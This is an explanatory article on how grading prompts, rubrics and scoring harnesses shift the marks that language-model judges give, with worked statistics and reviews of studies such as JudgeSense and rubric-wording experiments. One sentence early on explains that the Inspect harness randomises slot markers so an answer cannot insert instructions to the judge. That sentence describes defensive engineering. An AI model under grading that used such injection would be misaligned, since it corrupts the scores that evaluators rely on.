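# How Prompts, Rubrics and Scoring Software Change the Grades Language Models Give Across Subjects

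## How a language model grades an answer and what can move the grade

To grade an answer with a large language model, a researcher, company or school gives the model the question, the answer and some instructions, and the model returns a grade or a verdict. Researchers call a model in this role a judge. These models now grade student essays, law exams, clinical summaries and the output of other language models.

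The grade depends on the grading prompt and the harness as well as the answer. The grading prompt is everything the judge reads apart from the answer: the instruction, the scale, any examples or background, and often a rubric (the written scoring criteria). The harness is the software that builds the grading prompt, calls the judge, reads its output and computes the score.

Using language models to grade text became much more common after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,334 papers on text generation. Under 1% of the papers from before 2023 used a language model as a judge, compared with 46% of those from 2025. Only 16% of the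 2025 papers checked the judge against human evaluation.

### From answer to score

Inspect, an evaluation harness from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), fills slots in a template to write the prompt for the judge, the model that grades the answer. UK AISI's *Model Grading* explains that if a model answers "Paris" to "What is the capital of France?", the software puts the question in one slot, the reply in another and the grading criterion ("The answer should name Paris") in a third. The last slot holds instructions asking the judge to reason first and then finish with "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect. The markers around each slot include a random code, new for every request, so that an answer cannot contain a matching end marker followed by instructions to the judge.

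The harness sends the assembled text to the judge, which the user can choose. If the user doesn't choose one, Inspect uses the model being evaluated, which then grades its own answers. The judge also runs at its provider's default temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, so a borderline answer can pass on one run and fail on the next.

The judge replies in prose, and the harness has to find the grade in it. Inspect looks for the last "GRADE:" in the text, so a "GRADE: C" that the judge quoted earlier in its reasoning does not count. If Inspect finds no grade, it leaves the answer unscored and does not ask again. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, repeats the request whenever the output breaks the required format. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that mix several cognitive domains, makes each of its five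 judges fill in a fixed data structure, so the software does not have to search prose for the grade.

How scoring software treats an unreadable verdict can change the reported accuracy. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four answers: the judge marks one correct and one incorrect, the scoring software crashes on the third, and the judge's verdict on the fourth is unreadable. Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5 because it counts only the two answers with readable verdicts. A harness that also counted the unreadable verdict as a wrong answer would report 0.33.

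After the model grades an answer, Inspect turns C into 1 and I into 0, combines repeated runs of the same question, and averages over questions. Users can combine the runs by mean, median or most common value. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* also shows how to report the share of answers above a pass mark, or a separate average for each category, such as physics and chemistry.

Faults in the software around a judge can look like properties of the judge itself. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), nine judges scored every answer three times, and at first 99.8% of the repeat scores were byte-for-byte identical. This was because a gateway between the harness and the models was resending stored replies; the judges themselves were much less consistent. Some judges also returned nothing, because the harness allowed enough output for a score but not for the reasoning those models write first.

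### Forms of grading

In the Paris example the judge scores one answer at a time, which is called pointwise or single-answer grading. In pairwise grading the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues note that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of competitors, while single scores can miss small differences and are likely to change more when someone replaces the judge. Pairwise results also depend on the order of the answers. Anand found that a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw its answer first. A ranking doesn't show whether a student's essay passed, so student marking needs absolute scores, as *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of judges on students' mathematics, points out.

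With either form, the grading prompt can include a reference solution. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues on mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong solution in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one.

Judges can also mark criteria one by one. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, sorts them by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric has one overall mark. An analytic rubric has a mark for each of several dimensions. In *BenGER*, for example, the judge scores ten dimensions, from the correctness of the legal result to terminology. The harness adds these scores into a mark out of 100 and converts it to the German scale of 0 to 18, on which a pass requires 50 of the 100 marks. An atomic rubric is a list of statements that the answer either meets or fails. The grading prompt in *Rubric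 Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) contains one such statement and instructs the judge to give a 1 if the answer fully meets it and a 0 otherwise, with no penalty for weaknesses outside that criterion.

The harness then has to turn the ones and zeros into a score. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, uses a weighted share:

$$s = \frac{\sum_r w_r\, y_r}{\sum_r w_r}$$

Here $y_r$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $r$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_r$ is the weight a human annotator gave that criterion. Suppose three criteria have weights 3, 2 and 1. An answer that fails only the second scores 4/6, or 0.67. If the annotator had given the second criterion a weight of 5, the same verdicts would produce a score of 4/9, or 0.44.

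Scoring software can send the model each criterion in a separate request or the whole rubric at once. The software in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) supports both but defaults to separate requests, because when a model sees all the criteria together, its verdict on one may affect its verdict on the next.

### What goes into a score

Educational measurement has long had to separate the quality of an essay from the habits of the person who marked it. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial for researchers who use judges to rate learners' English, carries the standard method over. It treats a score as a sum. For answer $a$, judge $j$, grading prompt $p$ and run $r$:

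$$X_{ajpr} = \mu + Q_a + S_j + P_p + (QS)_{aj} + (QP)_{ap} + (SP)_{jp} + (QSP)_{ajp} + e_{ajpr}$$

The overall average is $\mu$, and $Q_a$ is how far this answer's quality lies above or below it. $S_j$ is the judge's severity, which is negative if the judge tends to score lower than human markers or other judges and positive if it tends to score higher. $P_p$ is the amount the prompt adds to or subtracts from every answer's grade. The terms in brackets are interactions. For example, $(QS)_{aj}$ is the extra that this judge gives this particular answer, beyond the answer's quality and the judge's usual severity. The last term, $e$, is noise from run to run.

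$S$, $P$ and $(SP)$ move every answer up or down together without changing the ranking, while the interactions that involve the answer can reorder answers. Severity therefore matters when there is a pass mark, but not when the only question is which essay is best. Repeating the same request and averaging the grades reduces only $e$. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction using measurement theory, in which random error affects reliability and systematic error affects validity, so a judge can be extremely reliable and still wrong by the same amount every time.

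Severity is the simplest rater effect, and it can be large. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured a spread of 219 marks among 12 judges on a 1,000-mark scale. The other rater effects are part of the interactions.

Halo occurs when a judge's general impression of an answer affects its scores on separate criteria. For example, an essay can get extra marks for its use of evidence because it is fluent. If each criterion's score is written as its own sum, halo appears as a correlation across criteria between the judge's $(QS)$ terms for the same essay, which should be unrelated.

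Score compression occurs when a judge uses too narrow a part of the scale, so that weak answers score too high and strong ones too low. For example, a judge might give 38, 50 and 62 to answers worth 20, 50 and 80. The average and the ranking are correct, but the weakest student gains 18 marks and the strongest loses 18.

A judge-by-subject interaction means that a judge's severity or accuracy differs between subjects. For severity, the interaction is the average of $(QS)_{aj}$ over all the answers in a subject. If that average is −6 in physics and +4 in history, the judge is ten marks harder on physics than on history.

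Statisticians can estimate the terms separately from a crossed design, in which every judge or prompt scores every answer. Even then, $Q_a$ means only quality as these judges score it. Kishore shows this with simulated scores in which every judge is biased toward long answers. The method counted part of that bias as quality, but the judges' combined scores still correlated at .88 with the human marks.

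### Measures of agreement

Most studies test a judge by comparing its scores with reference marks, which are the scores of human markers. They summarise the comparison in a few statistics, which do not all depend on the same terms of the sum.

Correlation ranges from −1 to 1. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation measures how closely their rankings match. Neither changes if one grader scores every answer lower than the other by the same amount.

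Cohen's kappa measures agreement on categories, such as pass and fail, beyond what chance would produce. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal text extraction, gives the formula as $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. It also warns that kappa is very unstable when nearly all cases fall into one category. Kappa can be much lower than raw agreement. The best of 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) matched the reference verdicts 84.9% of the time on one benchmark, but its kappa was .511.

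Quadratic-weighted kappa suits ordered marks because it penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-mark difference counts nine times as much as a one-mark difference.

Macro-F1 also applies to categories. Each category gets an F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's verdicts for that category that are right with the share of true cases the judge found. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of these scores, so a rare category such as "fail" counts as much as a common one such as "pass".

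Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the judge's mark and the reference mark. Root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared gap, so a few large gaps raise it more than they raise mean absolute error.

### Two judges and five essays

Suppose two judges mark the same five essays out of 100, with a pass mark of 50. The numbers are invented.

| Essay | Judge A | Judge B | Result under A | Result under B |
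|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 35 | fail | fail |
| 2 | 52 | 42 | pass | fail |
| 3 | 58 | 48 | pass | fail |
| 4 | 63 | 53 | pass | pass |
| 5 | 72 | 62 | pass | pass |

Judge B gives every essay ten marks fewer than judge A does. Both rank the essays identically, and the correlation between their scores is 1.00, but 80% of the essays pass under judge A and 40% pass under judge B.

The other statistics do show the gap. Mean absolute error and RMSE are both 10. The judges agree on three of the five results, or .60, against .44 expected by chance, so Cohen's kappa is only .29. If judge A's marks were the reference, judge B's macro-F1 would be .58. Quadratic-weighted kappa on the raw marks is .63. Kishore lists .70 as the usual benchmark for both correlation and quadratic-weighted kappa, so judge B would easily meet it on correlation but miss it on quadratic-weighted kappa.

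Real judges also behave this way, though less neatly. In *CliniCIRCA* (2026), which builds summaries of psychiatric records, a judge counted the errors in each summary and a human annotator checked the count. Their rankings of the summaries correlated at .768, but their intraclass correlation, which also depends on how closely the values match, was .105 because the judge reported an average of 4.3 too many errors per summary. The six judges that Nagl and colleagues compared also differed in strictness but ranked 12 AI systems in nearly the same order.

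### When one subject scores lower than another

Now read the two columns differently. One judge has marked five history answers and given them judge A's marks, and has marked five physics answers and given them judge B's. History averages 58 and physics 48. With the same judge and the same grading prompt in both subjects, overall severity and the overall prompt effect cancel out of the difference. Leaving aside noise and any effect of the prompt that itself varies by subject, what remains is

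$$\bar X_{\text{physics}} - \bar X_{\text{history}} = (\bar Q_{\text{physics}} - \bar Q_{\text{history}}) + (\overline{QS}_{\text{physics}} - \overline{QS}_{\text{history}})$$

The physics answers may be ten marks worse, or they may be just as good and the judge ten marks harsher on physics. Both differences may also contribute to the gap, and any split that adds up to ten marks fits the scores equally well.

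The grading prompt often changes with the subject or the type of question, and then its effect no longer cancels out when grades are compared. In *BenGER*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 58.7 on published exam cases and 83.1 on short questions of legal doctrine. The short questions may well be easier, but the judge also marked them using a different rubric, with four dimensions instead of ten. A second judge helps only partly, because both judges may be hard on the same subject. To work out how much of the gap comes from the answers and how much from the judge, a researcher needs evidence other than the judges' scores, such as human marks for the same answers in both subjects.

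## Experiments that reword the instruction and keep the answer fixed

To test how much wording matters, researchers give a judge the same answer twice, with two instructions that ask for the same thing in different words. If the verdict changes, the cause is either the wording or the judge's own inconsistency. For example, *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) pairs "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." with "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

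### Subtracting the judge's disagreement with itself

Judges also change their verdicts even when the prompt stays the same. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark. The temperature was zero, the least random setting, yet a second run with the same instructions changed the outcome (win, tie or loss) on 21.2% of the prompts. The overall score moved by only about a point because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

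Yorke then added a sentence describing the task as coding assistance. With it, 23.3% of outcomes differed from those under the original instructions, but rerunning identical instructions changed 21.2% of outcomes without the sentence and 17.7% with it. Subtracting the average of those two rerun figures leaves 3.8 percentage points, most of it from the mathematics prompts, which the sentence described wrongly.

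Each instruction needs its own reruns. When Yorke asked for a verdict without reasoning, reruns changed only 2.0% to 7.0% of outcomes. Using 21.2% as the baseline for every instruction would have hidden part of the effect of leaving out the reasoning.

Subtracting the verdict changes that occur on an identical prompt can also reverse a comparison between judges. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) studied judges that read a record of an AI agent's actions and decide whether the agent broke a written safety policy, which serves as the rubric. When the policy was reworded, GPT-5.4-mini changed about 7.9% of its verdicts and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about 4.3%. But when the prompt stayed the same, GPT-5.4-mini still changed 6.8% of its verdicts, against 0.7% for Haiku. The rewording therefore accounts for 1.1 points of GPT-5.4-mini's changes, which is within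 the margin of error, and 3.6 points of Haiku's.

### JudgeSense

Bellibatlu and colleagues built JudgeSense from 880 items that people had already labelled. Depending on the task, the judge decides whether a statement is true (factuality), rates a summary from 1 to 5 (coherence), picks the passage that better answers a query (relevance) or picks the better of two chatbot replies (preference). They tested 25 judges from eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and Meta but not OpenAI, and ran all but one at temperature zero.

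Each task has five instructions, and each item comes with two of them. The judge receives the item four times, twice with each instruction. The Judge Sensitivity Score (JSS) is the share of items on which two verdicts match:

$$\mathrm{JSS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta(v_i, v_i')$$

Here $v_i$ and $v_i'$ are the two verdicts on item $i$, and $\delta$ is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they differ. Bellibatlu and colleagues calculate this score once for pairs of different wordings and once for repeats of the same wording, and take the difference:

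$$\Delta\mathrm{JSS} = \mathrm{JSS}_{\text{para}} - \mathrm{JSS}_{\text{rep}}$$

Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gave a summary the same coherence rating 99.8% of the time when the instruction stayed the same and 79.2% of the time when it was reworded, a loss of 0.206. The calculation doesn't use the correct label, so a judge that makes the same mistakes under both wordings gets a perfect score.

On average, rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks:

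| Task | Items | Average loss of agreement | Loss above 0.02, with judges grouped by company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 250 | 0.181 | yes |
| Factuality | 250 | 0.057 | yes |
| Preference | 130 | 0.045 | not established |
| Relevance | 250 | 0.034 | not established |

The first row means that rewording the instruction changed the ratings of about 18 more summaries in every 100 than a rerun did. The judges' losses on this task ranged from 0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 0.332 for Llama 3.1 8B. Among three Qwen3 models from Alibaba, the larger ones were not consistently steadier.

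Much of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale, because a verdict can change more easily when there are more ratings to choose from. Most changes were by a single point. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged ratings 1 to 3 into "low" and 4 and 5 into "high", the loss fell to 0.074, which is still the largest of the four but only about 1.3 times the loss on factuality.

The last column of the table accounts for similarities between judges from the same company. Seven of the 25 judges are Alibaba's Qwen models, and models from one company share training data and methods, so their results should not count as seven independent pieces of evidence. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore grouped the judges by company when they calculated the uncertainty, and tested whether the average loss was greater than 0.02, the smallest loss they thought would matter in practice. Coherence and factuality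 passed, preference narrowly missed, and relevance was not close. All four would have passed if every judge had counted as independent. The researchers chose 0.02 after seeing the first judge's results. With a threshold of 0.05, only coherence would have passed.

A withdrawn version of the benchmark included a factuality instruction with reversed polarity. It asked whether a response contained errors, so "NO" meant the response was accurate, while the other instructions used "YES" for an accurate response. A judge that answered both questions correctly was therefore counted as disagreeing with itself. The problem was detectable because every judge appeared to change its verdicts at nearly the same rate, whereas real sensitivity to wording would differ from model to model. The current version has no reversed questions.

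None of the four tasks covers a school or professional subject or involves marking student work with a rubric, so the losses don't show how much rewording an instruction would change a mark in history or physics. The coherence task is the closest to essay marking, since the judge has to rate a piece of prose on a scale.

### How noise hides the effect of wording

Bellibatlu and colleagues also ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness, which sent the items in batches of fifty and did not let them set the temperature. The measured loss was smaller than with direct calls on every task, falling from 0.206 to 0.124 on coherence and from 0.044 to 0.010 on factuality.

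On coherence, Haiku's agreement across wordings fell from 0.792 to 0.560, and its agreement with itself fell further, from 0.998 to 0.684. The measured loss is the gap between the two, so it shrank even though Haiku had not become steadier.

Some algebra shows why this happens. Suppose that on one item the judge gives verdict $k$ with probability $p_k$ under the first wording and $q_k$ under the second. The expected difference between agreement across wordings and agreement on repeats is

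$$\sum_k p_k q_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_k p_k^2 + \sum_k q_k^2\Big) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

If a judge always answers YES under one wording and always NO under the other, repeats of the same wording always agree and the two wordings never do. The difference, agreement between wordings minus agreement between repeats, is then −1. If noise makes the probability of YES 0.8 under the first wording and 0.2 under the second, repeats agree 68% of the time and the two wordings agree 32% of the time. The difference shrinks to −0.36, although the wording still reverses the judge's usual answer.

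A loss near zero is therefore weak evidence of stability when the judge often gives different results on repeated runs of the same prompt. Bellibatlu and colleagues did not interpret results for the 11 of 98 combinations of judge and task with repeat agreement below 0.90. Including them would lower the average loss on coherence from 0.181 to 0.158.

The formula also shows that the expected difference is negative whenever the wording has any effect, however small. A test for a loss greater than zero is therefore very easy to pass, which is why the threshold is 0.02.

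### Sensitive models or rigid scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity of language models to wording comes from how researchers score the answers. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 versions of each prompt, and scored each model in two ways. The rigid method compared the probabilities a model gave to the multiple-choice options, or extracted a written answer by fixed rules. In the other method, a judge, usually Gemini 2.0 Flash, read the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and decided whether the response matched the correct answer.

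On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the 12 versions under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With a judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. Using a judge also made the rankings of four open models more consistent across versions, raising their average correlation from 0.30 to 0.92. Rigid scoring had missed correct answers that came in an unexpected form. On MATH, a mathematics benchmark whose scoring rules can recognise equivalent expressions, the rule-based method was about as stable as the judge. This is consistent with the problem being crude matching rather than rule-based scoring in general.

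Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that Hua and colleagues compared ways of scoring a model, so they did not measure how stable the scorer was. This seems to me a correct reading of the study's design, because Hua and colleagues never reworded the judge's own instruction. They did try GPT-4o-mini as a second judge on ARC-Challenge, with similar results, and they found close agreement between the judge and human annotators. But the judge always had the correct answer, and checking a response against a correct answer is easier than rating prose with nothing to compare it to.

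The argument about rigid scoring also applies to judges, because software has to read their verdicts. Rewording appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4.5's result on the JudgeSense relevance task by 0.158. But the software could not read 32.7% of its replies under one wording and 12.2% under the other, and every unreadable reply counted as a disagreement. Bellibatlu and colleagues do not treat this result as evidence about wording. Weng and colleagues had the same problem with Gemini 3 Flash. Its excess rate of changed verdicts was 7.6% when they left out unreadable replies and 26.6% when they counted them as changes.

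Unreadable replies can't explain the losses on coherence, though. No judge in JudgeSense produced more than 0.8% of them on that task.

### Rewording the rubric

A rubric can be reworded in more ways than a one-line instruction. Pol and Xie (2025), in *The Effect of Rubric Language on Essay Scoring Accuracy in LLMs*, tested the effect of a rubric's tone on ten essays from AP US History, an American secondary-school course. Experts had already marked the essays from 0 to 6. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o marked them using three versions of the rubric: the official one, one in positive language and one that emphasised deficiencies.

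With the official rubric, the models matched the expert mark exactly about 74% of the time. Their average marks were 0.2 points above the experts' with the positive version and 1.2 points below with the negative one. The negative version affected Gemini more than GPT-4o, especially on essays the experts had given a 3 or a 4.

Ten essays from one subject are too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably. But the 1.2-point drop, a change in severity, is unlikely to be due to noise alone. If each mark varied by about a point from run to run, the average of ten would typically vary by only about a third of a point.

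Weng and colleagues made more modest edits to their safety policy. They rearranged its grammar, replaced words with equally strong synonyms, or moved the exceptions from the middle of the text to a section at the front. After they subtracted the changes seen in reruns, these edits changed 3.5% to 7.6% of verdicts for three of the four small judges. Moving the exceptions had the largest single effect on two of the three, reaching 9.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no changes beyond those seen in reruns.

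Results for one rubric may not carry over to another. GPT-5.4-mini went from the least affected of the four small judges to the most affected when Weng and colleagues repeated the test with a second policy.

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, try to reduce this sensitivity with a system called RULERS, which fixes the interpretation of the rubric before marking starts. A language model first turns the rubric into a checklist, which the software uses unchanged for every answer. The judge then marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and quotes evidence, which the software checks against the text where it can. Finally, a statistical model fitted to 200 human-marked answers converts the results into marks on the human scale.

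When GPT-4o-mini marked a large set of student essays, quadratic-weighted kappa with the human marks was .458 if the model simply read the rubric and gave a mark, and .708 with RULERS. The statistical adjustment that forms the last step of RULERS explains about a third of that gain, since applying it to the simple marks raised their kappa to .541. The contribution of the fixed checklist is less certain, because removing it lowered kappa to .677, a drop smaller than the standard error of that estimate.

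Hong and colleagues also gave the system a paraphrased rubric and one with the score levels in the opposite order, and its agreement with human marks stayed fairly steady. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because overall agreement can stay the same while individual marks change. Although a fixed checklist ensures that every essay in a batch is marked against the same criteria, a differently worded rubric might have produced a different checklist.

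### Do the two versions ask for the same judgement?

All these experiments depend on the two versions of the instruction having the same meaning. If the meanings differ, a judge that changes its verdict may be following instructions. One paraphrase in Hong and colleagues' test replaces "completely logical" with "flawless reasoning", which arguably sets a higher standard for the top mark.

Researchers often check paraphrases with software that scores the similarity of two texts. Pol and Xie required a similarity of at least 0.95 between their rubrics. A high score is limited evidence that two rubrics are equivalent, because a rubric that lists faults can score as very similar to one that lists strengths and still draw a marker's attention to different parts of an essay. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found almost no relationship between the similarity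 of two instructions and how often judges gave the same verdicts under both (a correlation of −0.11).

Subasic and colleagues also had annotators rate how far the two instructions in each pair required the same task, and the average rating was 76 out of 100. One pair shows why the average wasn't higher. The first instruction is to judge whether a reply is "understandable" and the second is to judge whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend", but a reply can be understandable without being easy to comprehend.

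Ten annotators then rated answers using the reworded instructions. Their agreement across the wordings, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two sets of verdicts), was .80. For five language models acting as judges, agreement averaged .40 in the results table, although the text also gives .24. The models' agreement had been .89 when the prompts were identical. So the differences in meaning were small enough for people to rate mostly consistently, but the models were much less consistent.

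These figures come from a temperature close to zero. At 0.7, a more common setting, the judges' kappa on *identical* prompts was only .39, so random variation at 0.7 lowered agreement as much as rewording did near zero. Rewording also had little effect on averages. The correlation with human ratings differed by no more than .02 between the default wording and the best one.

Weng and colleagues used the strictest test of whether rewording preserved the meaning. Three annotators compared each rewritten policy with the original on six points, including its scope, its exceptions and how much risk it tolerated, and all three had to agree that none had changed. On the first attempt, 97% of the rewrites passed, and the rest were regenerated until they did. The researchers acknowledge that moving an exception to the front may still make it more prominent.

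No independent reviewer checked whether the paired instructions in JudgeSense were equivalent. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran automatic checks, such as whether both versions allow the same answers, and published all 20 instructions so that readers can compare them. The five coherence instructions are very close in meaning. Each asks for a rating of a text's coherence from 1 ("incoherent") to 5 ("very coherent"). A change of meaning is therefore a poor explanation for the largest loss in the study.

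### Stability in a judge that ignores the rubric

A judge that ignored its rubric would pass every test of rewording, so researchers also need to make changes that *should* alter the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), not to be confused with Zheng and colleagues' similarly titled study, reversed the meaning of criteria from HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. The judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for answers written by a Gemma model and 32.2% for answers by a Llama model. Some of the unchanged verdicts may be correct, since an answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite, but rates this low suggest that the judge often paid little attention to the criterion.

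The judges in Weng and colleagues' study did better on a similar check. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, and nearly all of the changes went from unsafe to safe, as they should. These judges were using the policy, so a failure to use it can't explain the smaller changes in their verdicts after harmless rewording.

*RubricRobustness*, by Sharma, Kenstler and Liu, kept the rubric fixed and damaged the answers. Negating sentences in an answer sharply lowered scores on HealthBench and WildBench, another benchmark marked with rubrics. Irrelevant additions had much less effect, and the score often didn't drop by 25% until more than 35% of the sentences had been altered. This may not be an error by the judge, because a rubric that only lists what a good answer should include provides no basis for deducting marks for padding.

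## Experiments that change what the rubric contains

Rewording a rubric is meant to leave the standard the same, but adding a criterion, changing a criterion's weight or spelling out what each mark requires can change it. A different score is then not necessarily an error. If a teacher adds ten marks for originality, an accurate but unoriginal essay should score lower relative to more original ones. In the notation of the first section, $Q_a$ now refers to a different quality.

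People's verdicts change with the rubric too. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) had three engineers decide whether 52 machine-written patches fixed the intended bugs. Each engineer judged the patches twice, once with their own rubric and once with a colleague's. An engineer's two sets of verdicts agreed with a kappa of only .35 to .49, while two engineers using the same rubric reached .53 to .84. Much of the disagreement between the engineers therefore came from differences in their rubrics.

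### What a total rewards

*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) shows how much a total score can depend on the choice of criteria. The study used 30 Korean argumentative essays, six by school students and 24 by four language models. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature, rather than a model, marked every essay on 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. The models' essays averaged 71.79 and the students' 53.44, a gap of 18.35 points.

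| Criterion | Maximum | Students | Models | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard usage | 10 | 5.28 | 10.00 | +4.72 |
| Suitable register | 5 | 1.39 | 4.86 | +3.47 |
| Creative content | 10 | 4.44 | 1.39 | −3.06 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | 5 | 3.89 | 2.71 | −1.18 |
| Creative wording | 10 | 1.39 | 0.64 | −0.75 |

Spelling and register account for 44.7% of the gap. An essay gets all ten spelling points if it has fewer than one error per 100 words, and every reader gave every model essay all ten. Half of the rubric's points are for expression, compared with 10 of 45 in the official Korean framework that the readers adapted.

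Students still came last when Park and Han gave all 16 criteria equal weight, so the weights alone don't explain the gap. But dropping criteria can reverse the result. With the same essays and readers, a rubric containing only the last three criteria in the table would have given the students 9.72 points out of 25 and the models 4.74.

That reversal is less certain than the overall gap, because the readers agreed poorly on those three criteria. The intraclass correlation for a single reader was between .09 and .19, compared with .61 for the total, and one reader found the models' Korean more natural than the students'. The readers also guessed the source of each essay while marking it, and they had helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier set came from models. Their beliefs about the source may have affected their marks.

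A judge that reproduced these readers' marks perfectly would show the same 18-point gap, and that gap would come entirely from the rubric and the essays.

### Short rubrics and long ones

Most experiments on rubric content keep the criteria and change how much the rubric explains them. Yoshida (2025), in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, had four models from 2024 mark 12,100 essays by learners of English. One prompt contained the 375-word rubric that human experts had used, another had a 78-word summary, and a third had no rubric and only a request for a rating from 0 to 5. Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B agreed more closely with the experts when they had a rubric. But compared with the summary, the full rubric raised agreement (quadratic-weighted kappa) by less than .01 for Claude and Llama and made no detectable difference for GPT-4o-mini. Gemini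 1.5 Flash agreed less with the experts as the rubric got longer, because it gave higher marks.

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, compared an even shorter prompt with full guidelines. The short one named the traits to score, such as "Grammar", and gave the scale. The guidelines added a description of every score level. Their five judges were older open models, three from Meta's Llama 3.1 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. The best of them, Llama 3.1 70B, had these results:

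| Essays | Scores required | Weighted kappa, labels | Weighted kappa, guidelines | Average error, labels | Average error, guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | one overall mark | .533 | .601 | −0.39 | −0.05 |
| ELLIPSE | six traits | .321 | .235 | −0.66 | −0.83 |
| DREsS | three traits | .414 | .394 | −0.19 | −0.34 |

Kucia and colleagues conclude that guidelines help with a single overall mark and that labels usually work better for separate traits. All five judges fit this pattern on ASAP 2.0 and DREsS, but on ELLIPSE the guidelines lowered agreement for two judges, raised it slightly for two and made no difference for one. The pattern may also have a cause other than the number of traits. ASAP 2.0 contains essays by American school students, while the other two collections contain essays by learners of English, who may lose more marks under a strict description of "sophisticated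 control".

The results for Llama 3.1 70B show two reasons for the lower agreement on ELLIPSE. For phraseology, the guidelines made the model's marks more severe, moving the average error from −0.74 to −1.07. They also compressed the marks further, reducing their standard deviation from 0.49 to 0.39, compared with 0.66 for the human marks. Kucia and colleagues suggest that long definitions of several traits interfere with one another, but they did not test this.

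Listing traits in a rubric also doesn't guarantee that a model assesses each one separately. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, examined the internal activity of 25 small open models while they scored answers from a Taiwanese test of English. They took 26 good answers and had another model damage one trait at a time, such as grammar or vocabulary. For each trait, they averaged the difference in a scoring model's activity between the good and damaged versions to get a direction. They then pushed the activity along one of these directions and measured how the score changed. If the models scored traits separately, the grammar direction should have had a much larger effect than the vocabulary direction on an answer with damaged grammar, but the difference was only about 2% of the effect.

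This looks like a halo effect, but none of the 25 models had been trained to follow instructions and the largest had about 10 billion parameters, so current models may separate traits better.

### Twenty-seven prompts for the same essays

The value of a detailed rubric could depend on what else the grading prompt contains. Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, varied three parts of the prompt at once:

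| Part of the prompt | Least | Middle | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric detail | no rubric | short description of each grade band | full rubric for the assignment |
| Grade distribution | nothing | for example, that about 25% of essays get a First | the same, with a warning that language models compress scores |
| Scoring procedure | give a mark directly | assess substance, evidence and clarity, then give one mark | choose a grade band, weigh the evidence for and against it, then give a mark |

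Combining the levels in every way gives 27 prompts. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each marked the same 153 undergraduate psychology essays with every prompt. About 50 essays came from each of three UK universities, and university staff had already marked them on the usual percentage scale.

For each judge, Corsi and colleagues calculated the root mean square error (RMSE) under each prompt. They then estimated how much of the variance among the 27 errors each part of the prompt explained, with 95% intervals in brackets:

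| Part of the prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric detail | not significant | not significant | 57% (29–78) |
| Grade distribution | 24% (3–48) | not significant | not significant |
| Scoring procedure | 32% (6–56) | 35% (8–60) | not significant |

These are shares of the differences in error between prompts. They don't mean that rubric detail explains 57% of the differences in Gemini's marks.

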